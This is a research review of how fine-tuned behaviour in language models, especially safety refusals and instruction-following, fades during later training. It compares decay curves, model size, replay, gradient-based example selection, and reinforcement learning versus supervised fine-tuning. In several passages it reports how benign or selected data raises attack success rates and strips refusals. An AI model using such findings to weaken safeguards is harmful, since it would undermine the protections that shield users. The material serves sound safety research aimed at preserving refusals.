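Even if a law predicted how likely a model is to refuse, a smooth change in that likelihood could look abrupt in a test. Suppose the log-odds of refusing, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), start at 4 and fall by 1 every 100 updates. The chance of refusing is then:

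| Updates | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusing | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |

The probability of refusal falls by 10 percentage points over the first 200 updates and by 38 over the next 200, although the underlying change is steady. If the model always gives its most likely response, it will refuse this request until about update 400 and then stop. A real test contains many requests, and the model would stop refusing them at different times, so the overall refusal rate would decline more gradually.

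Instruction-following scores are also hard to predict from loss, in this case because they depend on the whole response. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports larger drops on IFEval than on multiple-choice tests. In one case, further training cut the average length of Qwen3-4B's IFEval responses from 1,721 characters to 572. The paper suggests that shorter responses may partly explain the lower score.

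The closest thing to a law for how refusals fade is theoretical. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* derives that the damage grows with the fourth power of training time. The damage grows with the square of how far the weights move in the directions to which refusals are sensitive, and that distance grows with the square of time because the training curves into those directions only gradually. If the training pushes into the sensitive directions from the start, the distance grows in proportion to time, so the damage grows only with the square of time.

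Both versions predict that the damage accelerates, whereas in the fitted laws it slows down. The prediction and the fitted laws could both be right, because *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* covers only the beginning of training. It also measures damage as the fall in the log-probability of good responses, not in the refusal rate, and its experiments did not fit the fourth-power formula to refusals measured over time.

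### The shape of measured decay curves

Instruction-following seems to fall quickly at first and then more slowly. In Jindal and colleagues' run, Llama 3 lost 6.1 points on IFEval over the first 100 million tokens of news, 2.4 over the next 400 million and 4.2 over the last 500 million, with no sign that the decline was stopping. A power law that matches the total drops at 100 million and 1 billion tokens has an exponent of about 0.32, within the range that Bethune and colleagues found for pretraining loss. But it predicts a drop of 10.2 points at 500 million tokens, when the actual drop was 8.5, and three measurements are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

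Skills from fine-tuning on particular tasks also faded quickly at first and then more slowly. *FOREVER* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on a series of tasks and tracked its loss on the earlier ones as it learned the later ones. That loss rose about seven times as fast per update in the early phase as it did afterwards. This is direct evidence of the pattern, though it comes from one model and one order of tasks.

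A score can even partly recover on its own. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people, accuracy on the original questions collapsed early to about 10%, then slowly rose to about 20%.

How fast refusals fade depends heavily on how the later training changes the weights. The table shows attack success rates from Guo and colleagues after training on 100 and 5,000 Alpaca examples. The second row shows results for a version of Llama that the researchers had given extra safety training with DPO.

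| Model | Method | Before | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | All weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DPO | All weights | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, nearly all the damage to refusals came from the first 100 examples, or 25 updates, and increasing the data to 5,000 examples made little difference. This levelling off may be partly an artefact, because 5,000 examples also ruined much of Llama's general ability, and a model that can barely answer questions will give few harmful answers. With LoRA, refusals held up at first and weakened later, especially in Llama.

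Guo and colleagues liken the sudden collapse to a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing. But their table has no measurement between the original model and the one trained on 100 examples, so the refusals could have declined steadily over those 25 updates or vanished in two or three of them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites some experiments in which refusals fell sharply within five updates, and others in which models stayed stable for several updates and then failed rapidly.

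Refusals can also fade very little. In a control run for *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples and tested it repeatedly during training. Refusals stayed close to their starting level throughout, and after 1,000 updates only 4% of responses to harmful requests lacked a refusal phrase. Similar controls ended at 2% with 1,000 dialogue summaries and 3% with 1,000 maths problems.

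Guo and colleagues' longest LoRA runs used twice this learning rate and more than six times as many training examples, counting repeats. The two studies also differed in their harmful requests and in how answers were judged, so the flat curve does not contradict the later decline in Guo and colleagues' Llama model.

A steady decline in safety is easier to find when the new data contradicts the safe behaviour. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B became less safe with each pass through a set of maths problems mixed with harmful examples.

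*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* gives the clearest examples of delayed decline, because it tested a model on an artificial grammar often enough to show when each decline began. The deleted rules at the grammar's four levels started to disappear from the output at different times. When training kept three rules for each symbol, each level lasted about 1.7 times as long as the one before, and with five rules about 2.2 times as long. The model learned these rules in pretraining, so the timings do not carry over to refusals, but they show that one training run can suppress some habits before others start to change.

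A good result soon after later training begins is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour will last. A developer who tested Guo and colleagues' LoRA-trained Llama after 100 examples and not again would have found it safer than the original and missed the later decline.

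## Do larger models keep their fine-tuned behaviour longer?

Larger models do not reliably keep fine-tuned behaviour longer. Some studies found less forgetting in larger models and others found more, partly because the studies tracked different kinds of learning and measured forgetting differently. Few tracked refusals or instruction-following.

### Two early studies with opposite results

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, studied how networks lose skills learned in fine-tuning, mostly in image classifiers. They pretrained networks of several sizes on about 14 million labelled images, then fine-tuned each to recognise five kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, and afterwards five others, such as dogs and ships. Each task had its own output layer, so the new answers could not simply replace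 the old ones.

A model may forget little simply because it hardly learned the new task. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore compared models by the best accuracy each could reach on the new task at a given accuracy on the old one, trying several learning rates and training lengths. Larger models did better by this measure. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on the old task while learning the new one, and a network with 86.7 million lost less than half a point.

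Larger networks forgot less only when they were pretrained. When networks learned the two tasks from scratch, larger ones forgot about as much as smaller ones. Lee (2024), in *The Impact of Model Size on Catastrophic Forgetting in Online Continual Learning*, also trained image networks from scratch and found no consistent benefit from size.

Ramasesh and colleagues ran one experiment on language models, which ranged from 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters. They trained each model on film reviews for 1,500 steps and then on English Wikipedia for 10,000, and measured how often it predicted the next token correctly. Larger models reached a higher best combined accuracy on the two kinds of text. But larger models predict text better anyway, so this is weaker evidence about forgetting than the image results.

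One possible explanation is that larger networks keep different skills more separate. In the pretrained image networks, the internal activity for different kinds of object overlapped less in larger networks. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026), which studied how early training hinders later learning, similarly found that larger networks generally reused fewer of the same units for the new data and that the early training hindered them less. These are correlations, so they don't show that the separation prevents forgetting.

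Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the opposite, that larger models forget more, but they measured the loss of abilities that come largely from pretraining. They took four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model already trained to follow instructions, and trained each on five tasks in turn, including simplifying text and writing headlines. After each task, they tested general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by an average of 9.5% from their starting level for the model with 1.1 billion parameters and 18.4% for the one with 7.1 billion.

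Luo and colleagues suggested that the larger models fell further because they had started higher, and the MMLU scores support this. The smallest model fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%. Guessing would give 25%, so every model ended close to chance. The largest model's higher forgetting score mainly reflects its higher starting score.

### Points lost and share kept

A larger model can lose more points than a smaller one and still keep a greater share of what it learned. The table shows an invented example, where each score is the percentage of instructions the model follows.

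| Model | Base | After original fine-tuning | After later training | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 40% | 20% | 20 | 0.33 |
| Large | 10% | 90% | 60% | 30 | 0.63 |

The large model lost more points than the small one, but it kept a larger share of its gains from fine-tuning because those gains were much bigger.

The same thing happened when Ramasesh and colleagues measured how much their networks forgot of the pretraining task itself, which was sorting images into about 26,000 categories. Fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers reduced accuracy on this task from 27.2% to 0.9% in a network with 5.7 million parameters, and from 37.0% to 7.8% in one with 19.6 million. The larger network lost slightly more percentage points (29, against 26 for the smaller one) but kept a larger share of its original accuracy (21%, against 3%).

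Luo and colleagues' forgetting score is already a percentage of the starting score, but it includes points a model could get by guessing. Their reading test also has four options per question, and on that test the models stayed above the 25% expected from guessing. The last column of the table shows the share of its score that each BLOOMZ model kept after 25 points are subtracted from both the starting and later scores.

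| Parameters | Start | After five tasks | Points lost | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8% | 27.3% | 9.5 | 0.19 |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7% | 30.1% | 12.6 | 0.29 |
| 3 billion | 48.3% | 31.4% | 16.9 | 0.27 |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8% | 33.1% | 15.7 | 0.34 |

After this correction, the largest model kept the most and the smallest kept the least. But the correction does not always reverse the result. In mT0, a related family that Luo and colleagues also tested, the 1.2-billion-parameter model kept 0.45 of its above-chance reading score, while the 3.7-billion-parameter model kept 0.34.

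Part of BLOOMZ's reading score came from instruction tuning, so part of this loss is decay. Luo and colleagues also trained the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, BLOOMZ's base model, on the same five tasks. BLOOMZ began 10.5 points ahead of BLOOM and finished 1.5 points ahead, a retention of 0.14. They ran this control at only one size, so it doesn't show whether larger models keep more of their instruction tuning.

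### Forgetting across the Pythia models

The Pythia models can be compared over a much wider range of sizes. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained Pythia base models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured the average rise in their loss on English text and code. This rise shows how much pretrained knowledge they forgot, since the models had no assistant behaviour to lose.

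| Parameters | Korean tokens per parameter | Learning rate | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.247 | 0.00003 | 1.45 |
| 410 million | 0.099 | 0.0001 | 0.66 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.028 | 0.0001 | 0.47 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.006 | 0.00003 | 0.11 |
| 12 billion | 0.003 | 0.00003 | 0.10 |

Forgetting fell steadily as model size increased, but every model was trained on the same 40 million new tokens, so larger models also saw less new text per parameter. Han and colleagues point out that this comparison cannot separate the effect of model size from the effect of text per parameter.

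The learning rate also varied. Han and colleagues generally trained each model at the rate at which it learned Korean best, but they used a lower rate for the smallest model because its training collapsed at its best rate. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same amount of Korean, its loss rose by 0.14 at a learning rate of 0.00003 and by 0.63 at 0.0001. This gap is about as large as the one between the 1.4-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models, so the learning rate alone could account for the difference between those two models.

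When trained on Korean text at equal rates, larger models still forgot less, as the table shows for the 410-million and 1.4-billion models. But the larger of these two forgot more when both were trained at equal rates on maths text or computer code. On maths, the loss rose by 0.043 in the smaller model and 0.056 in the larger. On code, it rose by 0.080 and 0.083.

Han and colleagues then extended the Korean training of the two largest models to 160 million tokens. Between 40 million and 160 million tokens, the rise in loss grew from 0.24 to 0.31 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the 12-billion-parameter model, which was trained at a lower learning rate than before. Han and colleagues conclude that the largest models had forgotten little because they had been trained on little new text for their size, not because they were large.

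The extended runs support much of this conclusion. The learning rate in these runs was still high at 40 million tokens, which inflates the earlier figure for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A separate run that ended at 40 million tokens gave a rise of only 0.11. Compared with that run, training on four times as much text nearly tripled the forgetting. By 160 million tokens, the model had trained on 0.023 tokens per parameter, close to the 0.028 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model in the table. More than half of the gap between the two models had disappeared, and the larger model's lower learning rate may explain the rest. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) likewise cites earlier work in which longer training eliminated the benefit of size.

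Much of the forgetting occurred in the output embeddings, the weights that give each possible next token its score. A training step raises the score of the token that actually came next and lowers the scores of all the others. An English word that never appears in the Korean text therefore only ever loses ground. The push is tiny, but it always points the same way, and the Adam optimiser enlarges it. For a steady gradient *g* and learning rate η, Adam changes a weight by about:

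η × |g| / (|g| + ε)

The constant ε is normally 0.00000001. With that value, a gradient of 0.0000001 moves the weight by 91% of the learning rate, almost as far as a gradient a thousand times larger would. If ε is 0.0001, the same gradient moves it by only 0.1% of the learning rate.

Han and colleagues tested eight models, raising ε to 0.0001 for the output embeddings alone. In seven of them, this prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting without reducing how much Korean the models learned. The effect was at least as strong in the largest models, at 60% for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and 65% for the 12-billion-parameter one. The eighth model, the smallest Pythia, was unstable in training.

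This explanation applies mainly to text with unfamiliar vocabulary. When Han and colleagues trained on the English instructions in Alpaca, freezing the output embeddings prevented less than 3% of the forgetting in the two Pythia models they tested. So the output embeddings probably don't explain why refusals weaken after training on ordinary English instructions.

### Pretraining length and the number of trained weights

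Models in the same family can also differ in the amount of pretraining text per parameter. To separate this from size, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, pretrained small models on English and then trained them on Spanish until they reached a set loss. Among models with 6 million parameters, those pretrained for longer forgot more English. When the researchers pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss on English, the larger ones forgot less.

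Their explanation is that a small model trained on a great deal of text has little spare capacity, so it must overwrite old information to store anything new. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold at most about 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues trained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens. Every Pythia model was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 160-million-parameter model and 25 for the 12-billion-parameter one. Differences in spare capacity may therefore also have contributed to the trend among the Pythia models.

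Ramasesh and colleagues found that longer pretraining had the opposite effect on their image networks, which forgot the first fine-tuned task less. The two results are compatible, because Marek and colleagues measured the loss of pretrained knowledge, whereas Ramasesh and colleagues measured the loss of a skill added afterwards. Bethune and colleagues' scaling law, which predicts that larger models forget less, also concerns pretrained knowledge.

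The number of trained weights also complicates the comparison, because researchers often use LoRA for models that are too large to train in full. For a *d* × *d* matrix, which has *d*² weights, LoRA with rank *r* trains 2*dr* numbers. At rank 16, this is 3.1% of the matrix's size when *d* is 1,024 but only 0.8% when *d* is 4,096. Using the same rank for every model therefore restricts the larger ones more.

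Guo and colleagues found that refusals can survive LoRA training far better than training of all the weights, so using different training methods for different model sizes would be worse.

Forgetting also depends on which weights are trained. LoRA normally leaves the output embeddings frozen. When Han and colleagues trained those as well in Qwen2.5-0.5B, forgetting of pretrained knowledge increased 23-fold.

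### Refusals and instruction-following

The few direct comparisons within a model family do not consistently show larger models keeping more of their fine-tuned behaviour. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B kept less of its gain in instruction-following than Qwen2.5-3B did, both after training on invented news and after training on biomedical text, though the two models may have been trained at different learning rates. CapTrack found no consistent effect of size across a wider set of behaviours, and *RL's Razor* (2025) found that size did not change the trade-off between learning a new task and keeping older abilities.

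In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests, the larger of two Llama models kept its refusals slightly better. Maths training weakened refusals about equally in the 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models, but training on yes-or-no questions weakened them more in the smaller one. However, the two models came from different Llama releases, so their original safety training may also have differed.

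Such differences in safety training could easily affect the result. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with the same few words. In their experiments, such fixed refusals survived further training on harmless data less well than responses written for each request. A fair test of size would therefore give every model the same safety training. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) comes close, training Llama 2 base models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the same kinds of safety data. At both sizes, safety was less robust when that data resembled the later training data.

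Even a much larger model can lose refusals after training on harmless data. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to select harmless examples that were likely to weaken refusals. These examples also weakened refusals in the 13-billion and 70-billion versions. *TamperBench* (2026) found that models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters became about as unsafe as their 8-billion counterparts after training on openly harmful examples, although such training tests something other than decay.

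There is very little evidence at frontier scale. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, and leave open whether refusals are as fragile in the largest models. Qi and colleagues showed that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a leading commercial model in 2023, lost some of its refusals after training on harmless data. But OpenAI has not published that model's size, and the experiment did not compare it with a smaller version.

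## Which data and training methods cause less decay?

Developers who train a chat model further can reduce decay by mixing in some data from an earlier training stage, which is called replay, or by leaving out the examples that do the most damage. They can also change the training method, either by training the model on its own outputs, as reinforcement learning does, or by training fewer weights.

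### How replay works

Replay changes the direction of each training step. If a share ρ of every batch is replayed data, the formula for how a small step affects the old behaviour gains a second term:

change in old loss ≈ −η × [(1 − ρ) × (g_old · g_new) + ρ × (g_old · g_replay)]

As before, η is the learning rate, and the *g* terms are the gradients for the old behaviour, the new data and the replayed data. If the replayed examples show the old behaviour, g_replay is close to g_old. The second product is then positive, so replay lowers the old loss. This effect usually gets stronger as the behaviour weakens, because the gradient grows with the loss. A small share of replay can therefore sometimes halt a decline.

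If the replayed data is pretraining text, the second product could be close to zero or negative. Web pages contain few examples of an assistant refusing a request, and Jindal and colleagues found that training on raw news text weakened instruction-following. Replaying pretraining text should therefore mainly protect pretrained knowledge, while replaying the original fine-tuning data should protect the behaviour it taught.

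### Replaying pretraining text

A little replay can preserve much of a model's pretrained knowledge. Bethune and colleagues' scaling law, for example, predicts that 1% replay halves the forgetting caused by 30 million tokens of scientific papers. Marek and colleagues obtained a similar benefit by adding a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replayed text

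The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss on replayed text can be the ordinary next-token loss or the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. In a 205-million-parameter model trained on maths text, the KL loss caused the least forgetting, and the next-token loss caused only slightly more.

Developers who lack the original pretraining text can have the model write a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling web pages and computer code. When they then fine-tuned the model on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, a KL penalty on the self-written text almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

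The same penalty worked equally well on the pretraining text of another model, OLMo 3. But ordinary next-token training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn a second new kind of text. None of the three tests measured instruction-following or refusals.

Replay can help a model learn the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained models with 150 million parameters on web text and then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. They mixed more web text into the fine-tuning stage and shortened pretraining to keep the total length the same. With the best share of replay, the models did as well on the new task as they would have without replay on up to 1.87 times as much of its data.

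Kotha and Liang suggest that replay steadies the first few steps of fine-tuning and reduces overfitting to a small dataset. The benefit depended on the new material being rare in pretraining. When they moved three-quarters of the code data into pretraining, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to navigate websites. Mixing in general instruction data, as a stand-in for the previous stage of training, raised accuracy by up to 4.5%. These experiments measure success on the new task, so they show that replay can be used without hurting that task, but not how well it preserves a behaviour. The main drawback is extra computation. A replay share of ρ requires 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps to cover the same new data, so 20% replay requires 25% more steps.

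The best share of old examples to replay is hard to know in advance. *Replay on Demand* (2026) avoids setting one by choosing among new and old examples according to how much the model's loss on each could still fall. The method used more replay as forgetting appeared, and it matched or beat fixed shares in continued pretraining. However, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that including the new subject in pretraining still helped at every level of replay tested, so replay does not provide all the benefits of earlier exposure.

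### Replaying the original fine-tuning data

Replaying even a small amount of the original fine-tuning data can protect a skill. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied reasoning adapters, which are small sets of added weights that teach a model to reason. An adapter trained repeatedly on the same solutions lost an extra 13.1 points in later training. When the adapter's own training texts made up 6.25% of each later batch, it lost only an extra 1.1 points, which was not clearly different from zero. The experiment covered only the gentler of several kinds of later training.

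Outside developers can seldom replay the original refusal data because companies rarely publish it. *GR-SAP* (2026) instead collects the chat model's own responses to a set of requests and mixes them into the new training data. Other researchers use public safety datasets, which may teach a different standard of refusal from the one the model originally learned.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated these two effects. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They added the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples. Of the safety examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer.

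In one kind of replay, the models learned to imitate the supplied answers. In another, they learned only to match the original model's scores for each possible next token in those answers. The table shows how Mistral's behaviour changed from its starting point, in percentage points. Without either kind of replay, both models answered more of the harmful requests than before.

| Use of the safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
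|---|---|---|
| Imitating the supplied answers | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| Matching the original model's scores | −5.4 | +5.1 |

Imitation replaced Mistral's original behaviour with a much stricter one. Matching the original scores kept both rates close to where they started. Llama showed the same contrast. Performance on the three tasks was similar with and without replay, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have missed the extra refusals.

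Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always used 500 safety examples, so their experiment does not show how few would be enough. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while training three chat models on school maths problems. More safety data generally meant fewer harmful answers but more refusals of harmless requests. With one safety dataset, a small number of examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again, perhaps because the models overfitted to the few kinds of harm it covered. The share of safety data needed therefore depends on the examples used.

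### Which harmless examples do the most damage?

A developer with no safety data can instead leave out the new examples that weaken refusals most. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested whether the size of an example's gradient identifies these examples. The gradient is large when the example's answer is very different from what the model would write. For a single token, the gradient on its score has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it, so the size is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.95 for one with a probability of 0.05.

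They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 of the 15,000 general instructions in Dolly, choosing either the examples with the largest gradients, those closest to the median, or a random sample. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Before | Largest gradients | Random | Near the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

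Choosing examples near the median instead of at random prevented roughly two-thirds of the rise for Qwen and three-quarters for Llama. The examples with large gradients came mostly from tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where a chat model would normally write much more. This fits Fraser and colleagues' conclusion that refusals weaken because the answers are new in content or format.

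Bach and colleagues then used LoRA to train three models on Dolly, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension, one after another. They kept only the 20% of each batch whose gradients were closest to the median. Compared with keeping a random 20%, this lowered the average attack success rate from 31.1% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 31.9% to 18.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 11.8% to 6.0% for Qwen3-4B. Ordinary training on all the data is a poor comparison because it used five times as many examples.

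Models trained on the selected examples did about as well on the tasks as those trained on random ones. The average task score was two to three points higher for the Qwen models and 0.4 points lower for Llama. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made all three models even safer but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The selection also increased computation by about 51%.

The size of the updates explains only part of the damage. When Bach and colleagues capped the gradients without removing any examples, Qwen2.5's attack success rate fell only from 36.7% to 31.2%. They suggest that large-gradient examples trigger elasticity, the hypothesised tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pretraining distribution. After training on those examples, the models' predictions were indeed closer to the pretrained model's and further from the chat model's.

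That evidence is weak, because any training that undoes part of the chat training would produce the same pattern. The gradients pointed only slightly more towards the pretrained weights than the gradients of the median examples did, and only in the last layers. The selection method uses only the size of the gradients, so it does not depend on this explanation.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

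If unfamiliar answers do the most damage, training a model on its own answers should do less. Such answers are called on-policy data, and reinforcement learning uses them at every step. *RL's Razor* compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each method on the same prompts, which covered maths, chemistry and the use of software tools. For supervised fine-tuning on maths and chemistry, stronger models wrote the answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only when its own answer was right.

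Like Ramasesh and colleagues, the researchers allowed for differences in how much each method learned. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best score each method kept on older tests at a given score on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the older scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially. The drop was largest in maths, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp fall in the older scores.

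They explain the difference by how much each method changes the model's answers on the new task. They measure this as the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the new prompts, so a developer can calculate it without data from older tasks. To test the explanation, they first trained a small network to sort pictures of digits into odd and even and to recognise items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

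The digit task accepts many answers, because any even digit counts as correct for a picture of a 4. Supervised fine-tuning pushed the network towards one arbitrary choice, such as always answering 0 for even digits, while reinforcement learning let it keep the answers it already tended to give. Across both methods, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

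The researchers also calculated the set of correct answers closest to the network's original ones. Supervised fine-tuning on these answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage came from the answers the network learned, not from the algorithm itself.

### Why on-policy updates stay close to the starting model

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already gives. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 20% and a wrong one 20%. If the reward treats both correct answers alike, training removes the wrong one and keeps the ratio between the others, which end at 75% and 25%. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that always uses the second answer takes that answer to 100%. Both models are now always right, but the second has moved much further:

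- After reinforcement learning: 0.75 × log(0.75/0.60) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.20) ≈ 0.22
- After supervised fine-tuning: 1 × log(1/0.20) ≈ 1.61

*RL's Razor* proves a general version of this result. Under certain conditions, which neural networks do not generally meet, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the closest model that always earns the reward. Like the example, the proof weights KL divergence by the new model's probabilities, which is the opposite direction from the one that best predicted forgetting. The difference is probably minor, since the proof's direction still accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment.

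On-policy training also has no systematic effect on choices that don't affect the reward. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and training reinforces whichever it gives. This raises the first answer's score by 0.4 in 60% of cases and lowers it by 0.6 in the other 40%, so the change averages zero. In supervised fine-tuning on someone else's answers, the changes don't cancel in this way, so training can also alter tone, length and layout when the developer only wanted to teach maths.

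### Is on-policy data the cause?

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, and in *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested which one matters. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction-following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game called Countdown, then measured the change in performance on the other tasks, as well as on a maths test and two safety tests. The table shows results for the two larger models in percentage points. "Loss" is the average fall on everything except the new task, so a negative loss is an improvement.

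| Model | New task | Gain, supervised | Loss, supervised | Gain, reinforcement | Loss, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
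| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Developers often add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning to keep the model near its starting point. Removing this penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. A simpler algorithm that does not compare an answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt learned less but also forgot little. *RL's Razor* found that learning from wrong answers does not explain reinforcement learning's low forgetting. An on-policy method that used only correct answers still forgot little, while an offline method that also used wrong ones forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.

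Data that is only approximately on-policy can also limit forgetting. Chen and colleagues also ran supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the model generated at the start of each pass through the data. This matched or beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new task, with little or no forgetting. Using only the original model's answers worked less well, perhaps because they stop being on-policy once the model has changed. In Llama 3.2 1B, training on the original model's answers lowered the other scores by an average of 6.9 to 34.6 points, depending on the new task.

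This result seems to conflict with Fraser and colleagues' finding that the same model stayed much safer when it trained on its own answers. But Chen and colleagues used a high learning rate for their small models, and lowering it reduced both the forgetting and the gain on the new task. They also mostly tested abilities, while Fraser and colleagues tested refusals.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of on-policy data with bell curves. The model's probability forms two humps along a line, a large one at −3.5 for what it already knows and a small one at 0.5. The new task is a hump at 3.5. To represent supervised fine-tuning, they take every training example from the new hump. The model's small hump first stretches towards it, and then the large one loses probability because no examples come from there. By the time the model has learned the new task, its overlap with the old knowledge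 has fallen by 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a complete match.

In the version that represents reinforcement learning, the model trains on examples it generates itself, including some from its large hump. The small hump moves to the new task and the large one stays almost intact. This result depends on the model starting with two humps. With only one, the model has to leave its old position to reach the new one, and reinforcement learning then loses slightly more than supervised fine-tuning (0.70 against 0.64). Under reinforcement learning, the model also begins to forget when the new task is very far from anything it already does.

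Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence than *RL's Razor* did. Across their models, tasks and methods, the correlation was 0.52, so a linear fit would account for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning produced the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but among the supervised runs a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not seem to determine forgetting by itself.

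### Does this apply to fine-tuned behaviour?

Both studies mainly measure prior capabilities, such as knowledge, reasoning and coding, much of which comes from pretraining. *RL's Razor* includes one instruction-following test among its six tests of prior capabilities, and Chen and colleagues include two safety tests, but both studies report their main results as averages, which could hide a change in refusals.

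The clearest evidence on assistant behaviour comes from Chen and colleagues, who also ran AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before the new training. Its win rate fell to 23.5% after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, to 11.6% after fine-tuning on knowledge, and to 0% after fine-tuning on Countdown. After reinforcement learning on the same three tasks, its win rates were 43.1%, 41.2% and 42.0%. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

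There is no score for the base model, but a win rate can't be below zero, so retention after supervised fine-tuning on knowledge questions was at most 11.6/41.6, or 0.28. Some of this loss may come from the model learning to answer everything in the style of the fine-tuning data. Even so, the contrast suggests that on-policy data also helps preserve at least some of what chat training adds.

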